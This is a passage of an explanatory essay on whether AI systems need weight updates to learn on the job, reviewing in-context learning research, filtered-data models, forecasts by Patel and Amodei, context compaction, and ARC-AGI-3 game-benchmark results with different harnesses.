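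Another reader asked what would happen if the first layer had direct access to the last layer's result for the previous token. The chain would then no longer have to pass through a single word, and a network with a very large internal state could in principle run a learning algorithm in that state while its weights stayed fixed. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle, but expects that training would never find such a solution and that running it would be extremely wasteful. If he is wrong, the serial-depth argument applies to today's transformers but not to fixed-weight networks in general.

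### What in-context learning can imitate

Von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a transformer's layers can do a small amount of ordinary learning. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's weights slightly to reduce its error. An example with invented numbers shows how a layer can achieve the same effect without changing its own weights.

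The context contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, followed by a new input, x = 3. The hidden rule is y = wx with w = 2. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and adds the step size, here 0.1, times the sum of each x multiplied by its remaining error. The first step gives

w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1,

so the prediction for the new input is 3 × 1 = 3. The same prediction can be written as

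0.1 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 3.

An attention layer can perform the calculation in this form. Attention compares the current input with each earlier one and uses the results to weight the information stored there. Here it multiplies 3 by each earlier x and uses the products to weight the y values. The layer can also replace the y values with their remaining errors, which are 1 and 2 in this example, so that the next layer can take a second step. The prediction is 4.5 after two layers and 5.25 after three, and it approaches the correct answer of 6 as layers are added.

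When von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers with a simplified form of attention on problems like this, the trained networks behaved very much like the constructed ones. A network with L layers can therefore take about L steps of gradient descent in one pass, which is the limit that Byrnes's argument needs. But a network may not need many steps. In this example, a step size of 0.2 gives the exact answer, w = 2, on the first step. A network can learn shortcuts like this for families of problems it has trained on, but it may have none for a problem unlike any of them.

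Transformers also appear able to work with symbols whose meanings are defined only in the context. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on arithmetic in which each symbol stood for a different element from one sequence to the next. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy even though they could not store a symbol's meaning in their weights. This counts against the simplest version of the "fresh eyes" argument. But the networks were trained on a great many sequences with the same kind of underlying structure, so the weights could store that structure, and only the meanings of the symbols had to come from the context. A linear algebra textbook, by contrast, introduces new ideas as well as new labels, and the ideas build on one another.

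De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes a position between the two camps. He argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples it receives, and does not explicitly encode what it observes.

### Algorithm distillation

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports more or less the experiment that Byrnes describes. The researchers ran an RL algorithm on many tasks and recorded its whole learning history on each, from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones. They trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far, then froze its weights and gave it new tasks. Its performance improved as its own attempts filled the context, and it needed less experience to improve than the original algorithm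 had.

*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) explains why algorithm distillation might work. The actions in a learning history get better over time, so a model can predict them accurately only if it captures how the original algorithm improves. Such a model should be able to improve at tasks of its own.

Byrnes thinks the experiments don't show this. A transformer's score may rise in a new task because it has learned how to learn, or because it has learned what good solutions look like and needs only a few attempts to tell which one applies. In one set of tasks that Laskin and colleagues used, an agent has to find a rewarded square in a dark room, and the square's location varies between tasks. A frozen model can do well by wandering until it gets a reward and then going straight back to that spot. It only has to remember one location, which is far less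 than a deep Q network learns.

Learning faster than the teacher doesn't show that a student has learned how to discover strategies, either. Byrnes compares the student to someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a difficult opponent in a video game, then wins on their own second try with the same strategy.

As a simple check, Byrnes proposes cutting off the recorded histories well before the teacher reaches its best play and training the transformer on what remains. Researchers could then see whether it performs better than anything in its training data, as the real algorithm would if it kept running. Byrnes found no such result in the papers he read. He notes that none of the four learning curves in the opening figure of the Mamba paper shows the transformer doing better than the teacher it saw in its context.

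This is a fair demand, and it makes his position testable. The missing result is weaker evidence than he suggests, because researchers may not have looked for it. Readers offered him two better candidates. OmniRL, a 2025 system, trained on many randomly generated tasks and then adapted to standard benchmarks it had not practised on, although it did not beat good RL agents trained directly on them. Another reader built a small network that imitates a well-known strategy for choosing between slot machines. It trained on runs of 50 pulls and kept learning sensibly up to the 100th. That strategy needs only a count and an average for each machine, which a network can easily hold in its activations. Nobody has yet shown a frozen model using its activations to imitate a learner with hundreds of thousands of weights.

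### Models that have never seen the material

When Byrnes described the linear algebra test, he said nobody had run it. Two kinds of experiment now come close. Some researchers train a model only on text from before a certain date, and others train one on modern text filtered by subject. They have to train from scratch because telling a modern model to forget what happened after a given year does not reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

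The best-known date-limited model is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program from examples. They gave a series of these models a standard set of Python programming problems, with other Python functions in the context as examples, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct.

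The models solved a few problems, and every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a slight change to a program in the context. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse operations, an idea it could have learned from books of its period. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size, but models with the same design and modern training data did far better throughout.

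These results fit Byrnes's view that models are good at using concepts from pre-training and poor at acquiring new ones from context. But these models had little chance to acquire new concepts from context. The model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf* gives a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about three pages of a book. The card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* gives the same figure for a model of 3.3 billion weights trained on older text. A textbook would not fit in either model's context window, and the programming test did not let the models write long chains of reasoning or run their programs to find errors.

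Clean cutoffs are also hard to achieve. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, because some later text got past the filters. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks with questions about 2,344 dated events, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on classical Chinese books from before 1840. An early version of the collection effectively stopped at 1644 but still contained twentieth-century material. Such leaks would make a model look better at learning from context than it is, so they can't explain talkie's poor results in Python.

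Linear algebra is hard to remove from training data with a cutoff date. Mathematicians were writing about matrices by the 1850s, so talkie's training data probably covers them. An 1840 cutoff comes before the word "matrix" entered mathematics, but by then Chinese mathematicians had been solving systems of equations with grids of numbers for well over a thousand years.

Filtering the training data by subject gives a more direct test. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion weights on 88 billion tokens of web text, from which they had removed nearly everything taught after Grade 5 of American elementary school, when pupils are about 11. The model writes fluently and has learned that gravity pulls things down. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, it answered that this was "a cat with two faces".

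Li and colleagues then tried to teach it harder mathematics by putting three worked examples of each type of problem in its context. They compared several ways of writing the examples.

| Examples in the context | Correct on elementary problems | Correct on harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in ordinary sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
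| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The best examples helped a little with elementary problems and not at all with harder ones, although the model copied their length and style. Short explanations of each method, written in words an 11-year-old would know, made no difference.

This is the closest published experiment to Byrnes's thought experiment, and its result is what he would expect. How strongly it supports his argument depends on how well a 5-billion-weight model represents today's models. Li and colleagues say that in-context learning may be weaker at this size than in the largest models. The explanations were about 60 to 130 words each, much shorter than a textbook, and the model had not been trained to work through unfamiliar material over thousands of tokens. The paper also describes hand-written solutions only for elementary topics, so it is hard to tell how closely the examples matched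 the harder problems.

Changing the weights did not help much either. Li and colleagues gave the model further training on example solutions, followed by RL on mathematics problems. Its scores rose clearly on elementary problems but only modestly on harder ones, and including problems from above Grade 5 in the RL made no difference. The same training produced much larger gains in a comparison model that had read unfiltered web text. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 billion to 5 billion weights helped with Grades 6 and 7 but had almost no effect on Grade 8.

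This result counts against the hope that RL during use will supply new concepts. The RL stage kept only problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, so it could make rare successes more common but needed some success to start from. The experiment doesn't refute Byrnes, however, because he claims that understanding must be in the weights, not that any small update will put it there. The further training on examples covered about 46 million tokens, or about 0.05% of the amount used in pre-training, and all of it was elementary. Nobody trained the model on textbooks for Grades 6 to 8, which would have been the natural comparison.

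That comparison would make the linear algebra test much more informative. One copy of a large model that has never seen linear algebra would get the textbooks in its context, with room to take notes and work through exercises. A second copy would train on the same textbooks. If the first failed and the second succeeded, that would strongly support Byrnes. If both failed, the problem would be something other than where the knowledge is stored. Filtering linear algebra out of the original training data would be expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that having a commercial language model label every document in their source collection would have cost about $46 million, so they used cheaper classifiers for most of the work. Linear algebra would also be harder to remove than Grade 6 mathematics, because so much of physics, statistics and ordinary code relies on it.

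## The case that context, notes and periodic retraining are enough

Byrnes is concerned with understanding that takes years to build, but Dwarkesh Patel's complaint began with more ordinary work. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can.) The models tidied transcripts, picked clips and co-wrote essays, and he rated them five out of ten. A new human editor might start lower, but she would notice what the audience liked, correct her own mistakes and become very good, while the model would stay at five.

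Patel compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. Each student gets one attempt, then writes notes for the next, who has never touched the instrument. Patel thinks no notes could be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first try. In August 2026, he used the comparison again in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* to argue that AI systems can't do whole jobs well if they keep only written notes between sessions.

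The saxophone example understates how useful notes are for office work. Playing is a physical skill that is very hard to put into words, and the students are complete beginners. A model that edits transcripts, by contrast, has already read a vast amount of edited prose, and its notes can include edited passages. Patel found that when he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the results, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs. The model could learn his taste from context, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

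Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel's emphasis on continual learning in November 2025. He said a human is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning instead. He imagined releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little and then learns programming or medicine. But he didn't say whether that learning has to change the model's weights.

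Patel still thinks AI systems can't learn a job as people do, but he has changed his forecast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. By 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He now thinks AI research has enough measurable goals for systems with such uneven abilities to do it, and that their successors will be more general. If he is right, systems that can't learn a job as people do could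 still do one important kind of research.

### What a model already knows

Dario Amodei doubts that learning on the job is the main obstacle. On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), he imagined ten million Nobel-winning biologists who cannot absorb any new information. He said they would be limited but would still make many breakthroughs. This is plausible because much research applies a known method to a problem it hasn't been tried on. A person might need a year to learn the methods of a neighbouring field, whereas a model has most of them from pre-training.

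In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a large number of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners. He was not certain of this, but expected the two to provide "a large fraction" of what was needed. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term", and said that a million tokens "can be days of human learning".

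Earlier in the same interview, Patel had asked why AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use Excel or Slack, if models can learn such skills on the job or soon will. Amodei answered that the environments are not meant to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early language model, trained on a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Likewise, he expects reinforcement learning (RL) to generalise as the practice tasks become more varied.

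Amodei also discussed why models need so much more data than people. He places pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, so a model has to learn from data some of what people inherit. Sutskever's interview contains a good objection. He said evolution might explain why people learn to walk or see so quickly, but probably not why they learn mathematics and programming quickly, because those skills are too recent. He concluded that people "might just have better machine learning, period". If he is right, models are missing something important, but they might still do a lot of research without it, since a system that starts out knowing more has less to learn.

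Patel's hardest example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told the biologist that this would be easy to train for. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist makes a hundred such small judgments a day, so nobody would build a training program for each. This is a good argument against custom training, but custom training is one way of changing the weights. The biologist needs a system that can learn from a few labelled slides and a spoken correction, and in-context learning could in principle provide that.

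### Longer context

Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. He said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel thought programming was a special case because the codebase, the full set of a program's files, acts as an external memory. Amodei answered that this supported his point, because a new employee might take six months to understand the codebase, but "the model just did it in the context".

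The case then depends on how much of a job is recorded in writing. In research, papers, data and code are written down, but a senior scientist's reasons for dropping a promising idea often aren't.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls Patel's problem "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that hardly anyone has given a model the full written record of their work. Everything he had published in the newsletter would come to about 500,000 tokens and fit in an existing context window, but he had never tried giving it to a model. He says, however, that models will need further training to learn the behaviour required for novel biological research, and that learning through context may not lead to what some people call superintelligence.

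If the record doesn't fit, the developer can enlarge the context window. Amodei said in July 2025 that "there's no reason we can't make the context length 100 million words today", roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He thought this would fill many of the gaps left by the lack of continual learning, but not all of them. In the 2026 interview he said "there's nothing preventing longer contexts from working" and called them an engineering problem, mainly because the servers have to store activations for every token. Patel pointed out that people report worse results when a context gets very long. Amodei said this may happen when the context is longer than those the model trained on.

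Context windows have grown more slowly than his 2025 remark might suggest. Lambert already listed Claude's window at a million tokens in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same limit in September 2026. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for its successor, Fable 5.2, or $0.20 per million read from the cache. A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens, so reading them once would cost about $1,040, and each later step that read them from the cache would cost another $26. A laboratory might pay that to solve an important problem, but few people would for everyday work.

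### Three weeks on one codebase

An agent whose work doesn't fit in its context window has to decide what to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent spends three weeks speeding up the software that processes a shop's orders. It works day and night and uses 150,000 tokens an hour, or about 76 million in total, but its window holds only one million.

When the context reaches 900,000 tokens, roughly every six hours, the harness has the model summarise the work so far in 5,000 tokens, clears the window and starts again from that summary. This process, called compaction, happens about 84 times over three weeks.

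On the third day the agent discovers why the nightly update sometimes freezes. Two processes lock the same records in opposite orders, so each waits for the other. The agent makes both processes sort the records first, which fixes the problem. Then the window fills up. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on AI memory, reports that compaction aims to keep key decisions, file changes and unfinished tasks. In this example, the result might look like this:

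| Before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|
| The changed code and its tests | All of it, because the files are outside the context |
| The decision to sort the records, and the tasks still to do | A line or two in the summary |
| The reason for sorting | Only what the summary or a saved note records |
| Four fixes that failed | Perhaps a brief mention, without the error messages |
| Activations computed from 900,000 tokens | None of them; the model computes new ones from the summary |

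A week later the agent finds a sort that looks slow and pointless. If the summary left out the reason for the sort, the agent may remove it and bring the freezes back. Patel says Claude Code often reverses improvements for this reason.

Repeated compaction makes such losses more likely. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten and about a 1% chance of surviving all 84. Even at 99% per summary, it has only a 43% chance of surviving all 84.

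A note in a separate file avoids this because later compactions don't rewrite it. Programming agents often load a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. For a larger store, the harness can use retrieval, which finds relevant passages and puts them in the context. One common method converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists, and then finds the passages whose lists are closest to the current question's.

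Retrieval works only if the agent searches at the right moment. An agent that is sure the sort is pointless has no reason to look up its history. A comment next to the line would work better, because the agent would see it just before making the change. A test that recreates the freeze would be better still, since it would fail if the agent ignored the comment and removed the sort. Few jobs outside programming have safeguards like these, which is a point in Patel's favour.

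Developers can also train agents to manage their own context. In a method called Context-Folding, the agent opens a separate branch for a subtask, such as tracing one error, and keeps only a short summary when it finishes. This reduces the active context about tenfold.

The lost activations matter most to Byrnes's argument. If the agent formed a new idea during those six hours, only its written description survives compaction. A sentence is enough to explain a locking error, but for a new scientific concept, the model would have to write an explanation that it could understand from scratch.

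### Learning from one version to the next

A later model can train on the full record of the work, including what the summaries left out. The developer collects the attempts, keeps those that passed their tests or that users accepted, and trains the next version on them. That version might check for a locking problem immediately, even in a codebase it has never seen. Learning then happens across versions, even though no single version learns after deployment. Amodei describes something similar as an inner loop, in which an agent learns within one episode, and an outer loop, in which it learns across many.

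Patel's ratings are consistent with this, though they are only rough impressions. In June 2025 he gave models five out of ten for work that included choosing clips, and in February 2026 he gave them perhaps seven for choosing clips. The models had improved without learning anything from him, though he still had no way to teach them his preferences permanently.

Byrnes's argument allows for this route, because he counts repeated training on a model's own output as continual learning. Sutton and Javed are more hostile to it and, according to Sequoia Capital, call synthetic data "a big mistake". But a record of real work also contains failed tests, measurements and customers' complaints, so it is closer to the experience they want than text a model made up.

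Patel relays AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents could do many different jobs and then return what they learned to one shared model. People can't merge their memories like this. Patel expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand consultant agents adding much more to the model than the next thousand.

How often developers should retrain a model is an open question. Replying to Patel's 2025 essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, described developers adding a round of training every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real jobs. Daily retraining is hard to distinguish from learning during use, and Cursor's five-hour cycle is faster still. The two sides then disagree mainly about how quickly a lesson has to be trained into the weights. A research programme lasting several years could wait three months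 for a new version, but a one-month project that depends on a concept formed in its first week could not wait that long.

Retraining a shared model doesn't work well for private knowledge, because many customers won't let a developer train on their work and the model shouldn't reveal one company's methods to another. Separate weights for each customer would solve this but are expensive to run, because a chip works efficiently only when it serves many requests with the same weights. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to make full use of the hardware, and that serving one person with a private set of weights could be a hundred times less efficient. Keeping one person's preferences in notes is much cheaper.

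A more basic problem is that a model can learn from records only what they contain. If fixed-weight models never form a new concept, training on their work may make the next version more skilled without making it more original. Any novelty would then have to come from the results of experiments.

### Mixing the methods

A middle view is that agents will use all these methods but need weight updates only when many new facts depend on one another. An editor's 500 preferences are mostly separate, so an agent can look up the rule about long pauses without knowing the one about background music. But in an unfamiliar field such as Byrnes's missing linear algebra, the tenth idea may require the previous nine, and if a search misses one, the others can be useless.

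The essay on AI memory gives a similar reason to doubt that notes will always be enough. It suggests that in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, while weight updates could create new ones. In an experiment it describes, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, in its context. The model lost much of the first language when it learned the second, but adding layers that updated their weights as it read nearly restored the original performance. A language is a good example of facts that depend on one another, but the model had only about 8 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model.

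Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Patel, thinks models may get better at learning on the job mainly through improvements to in-context learning. He sees the difference between people and models as one of degree. People are better at judging their own work and learn more from each attempt. He expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning from little experience, partly because developers can make up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power.

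### What each side predicts

Several people have forecast when AI will learn on the job like Patel's video editor. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any office job as well as a person, including what an editor learns in six months. The *AI 2027* co-author gave even odds of this kind of learning by the end of 2028. In February 2026 Amodei guessed that AI would match the editor in one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing". Lambert expected better context management in 2026 and in-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic made the boldest forecast, quoted in Transformer, that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By Patel's standard, it had not been solved by late November.

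An AI video editor would say little about open-ended research, so the table also covers other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If context, notes and retraining are enough | If weights must change during use |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games | A fixed-weight model with notes learns about as fast as a person and keeps improving | It soon stops improving, while the same model with weight updates continues |
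| Repeated tasks | Notes match weight updates at similar cost, even after long experience | Notes help at first, but weight updates pull ahead |
| Deployed products | Better context and new versions bring most of the gains | Frequent updates bring large gains that notes can't match |
| Research | Fixed-weight systems solve open problems and introduce concepts that other researchers adopt | They solve problems with existing concepts but add few new ones |
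| Training on a problem while solving it | Spending the same computing power on a longer search works about as well | Weight updates find solutions that a longer search misses |
| New model versions | Training on earlier versions' work leads to new kinds of research | It mostly improves skills that earlier versions already had |

The mixed view predicts that context will do as well as weight updates for large collections of separate facts but fall behind when the facts depend on one another. Unfamiliar games can test this because some have rules that a player can learn one at a time, while others require the player to combine several discoveries. Patel also proposes using such games to measure general progress, since the speed at which people master a new game is one of the main ways they still differ from AI.

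## Unfamiliar games: results with and without weight updates

The best-known test of learning in unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and no stated goal. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they have to explore each game, work out its rules and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits until they do. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and built the games from ideas people learn very early in life, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was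 less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

Each game begins with an easy introductory level, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games therefore test, on a small scale, learning in which one discovery depends on another.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, using half to test commercial models and half for its yearly competition. The private games are harder and have little in common with the public ones, so a high score on the public games is weaker evidence than one on the private games.

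To compare AI with people, the foundation recorded 486 members of the public trying 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that some of the people who tried each game solved it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

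### How the scoring works

The score for a level compares a, the number of actions the AI took, with h, the human baseline:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

The baseline is the number of actions taken by the "upper-median" player among those who finished the level, such as the third-best of five. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think, run code or reread its notes without limit. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game the model needed, not how much computing power it used.

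Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the AI takes 40. Then h / a is 0.5, and the AI scores 0.5², or 25%. It would have scored 100% with 20 actions and 4% with 100. The foundation normally stops a run at about five times the human baseline, which is 100 actions here.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth has a weight of 5/15, so a score of 25% on the fifth level adds about 8 points out of a possible 33. An AI that plays the first three levels perfectly and never finishes the fourth scores at most 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games. (The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, though the printed formula allows 1.15², or about 132%. Either way, no game can score more than 100%.)

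### Agents that changed their weights as they played

The first good results came from agents that updated their weights during play. In the summer of 2025 the foundation held a 30-day preview competition with three public games and three hidden ones. StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%.

StochasticGoose used a small image-processing network and a simple form of reinforcement learning (RL) to predict which actions would change the screen image. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes its play in a game where the player adjusts the volumes of objects to reach set heights. The agent made nearly 350 clicks with no result, then learned which parts of the screen responded and began to concentrate on those. The results table lists 18 completed levels and 255,964 actions for the agent.

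This is online RL, but the agent learned to predict only which clicks would do something, not which would help it win. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, came closer to learning the goal. It built a map of the screens it had seen and, whenever it made progress, retrained a small network to rank moves by how close they seemed to the next success. It scored 6.71% with 109,108 actions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both agents as exploring as many actions as possible to try to find a winning combination by chance.

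Fluxonian, an entry that used a language model, completed only five levels. But it took 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%, more than Blind Squirrel, because the scoring rewards efficiency.

These were small networks that independent developers built in about a month, so their results are weak evidence of what online RL could do with a large pre-trained model. But their slow start is typical of RL without pre-training. The 2015 version of DeepMind's deep Q network, the kind of learner in Byrnes's *Breakout* example, played each Atari game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the human tester it was compared with had practised for about two hours. Later agents closed much of this gap. EfficientZero, from 2021, beat the human score on the median game of a standard set of 26 after two hours of play, partly by planning with a learned model of the game. Updating weights therefore doesn't have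 to be slow, although EfficientZero still had to learn each game separately.

Weight updates can also interfere with one another within a single game. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2020 that when an Atari agent's score stopped rising, training on later parts of the game often damaged the skills it had used to get there. A new network that started from the same point could make further progress because it didn't have to preserve the earlier skills. A model that keeps notes has less of this problem, since writing down a rule for level five doesn't change the note about level one.

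Transfer has also been weak. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found in 2018 that a deep Q-network trained on one mode of an Atari game could do badly on another. A person who had learned the first mode would expect to do well on the second almost immediately.

John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, studied Atari under more realistic conditions. In a 2025 talk, Carmack described a robot that plays a real Atari console by watching the screen through a camera and moving the joystick. The game keeps running while the agent learns, whereas ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unlimited time between moves. Unlimited time favours language models, which can spend minutes reasoning about one action.

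### Why language models failed at first

At the launch in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the hidden games. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%.

Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why. The models often noticed what an action did but didn't build a theory of the game from it. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. But it never combined the two actions, rotating the container before dipping it, to reproduce the target picture.

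In another game, Opus 4.7 played on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions, but it kept the assumption on the second level and never recovered. Both models also treated new games as familiar ones, such as *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Breakout*, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. These failures fit Byrnes's view that language models fall back on familiar concepts when they need new ones.

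But some of the failures came from the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI investigated and found that the foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

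OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning available and used compaction to shorten long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI notes that its models are trained with their earlier reasoning available, so the original harness tested them under conditions they weren't trained for.

A better harness didn't help with every game. In the foundation's tests of a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Duke researchers built the harness around three public games, and the foundation concluded that success with a specially designed harness may not carry over to games its designers haven't seen.

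### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations.

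| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model played much better at every setting when it could reread its own reasoning. With memory preserved, even the setting with no extra reasoning beat the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with reasoning turned off. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of its thinking in private and then lose it.

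The gap gives some support to Patel's argument about notes. Astra chose what to write down and evidently left out things it needed later. But the remedy was to keep a fuller record in the context, which doesn't require changing the weights.

Astra also needed less experience than people did. In the run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

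Human players still cost much less. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, while the foundation paid them about $13 per game plus a small bonus for each game they finished.

A better harness accounts for only part of the progress. The figure of 99.9% was widely quoted beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the new model scored 62.7%. That improvement came mainly from developing a new model, and the further rise to 99.9% came from giving the new model a better memory. Both gains fit the view that context, notes and periodic retraining are enough.

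### How notes became a model of the game

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra wrote down where to click for each operation, for example "rotate=(49,18)", and recorded its plans as short lists such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. In another game, it kept track of the turn number, the player's position and facing direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

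Notes like these form a symbolic model of the game because they describe its state and rules in a way that lets the AI predict what a move will do. Suppose the notes place the player at (24,20), facing west, and include a rule that each step covers four cells. The AI can predict that one step west will lead to (20,20). If the next screen still shows the player at (24,20), the prediction was wrong and something may have blocked the way. After this one action, the AI can add a wall to its notes.

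Astra used a programming environment to turn such models into software. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for patrolling guards. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize says these results reflect the model and its tools together.

Other developers built this method into the harness. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) instructs a model to write a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The model corrects the function when a prediction fails and, once the function is reliable, uses it to search for a winning sequence of moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with the 13.3% that ARC Prize measured.

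This is close to the world model that Silver and Sutton want an agent to build from experience, but it is made of text and code rather than weights. A program also has an advantage over a small weight update, because correcting one line can change every later prediction that depends on it.

### Whether the weights stayed fixed

ARC Prize's account of the Astra runs doesn't say whether the model's weights stayed fixed during play, and OpenAI's article about harness settings doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol's did. TNW describes Astra's two results as "Same weights, different scaffolding", but these are the journalist's words. The claim that Astra learned the games without weight updates is therefore an inference.

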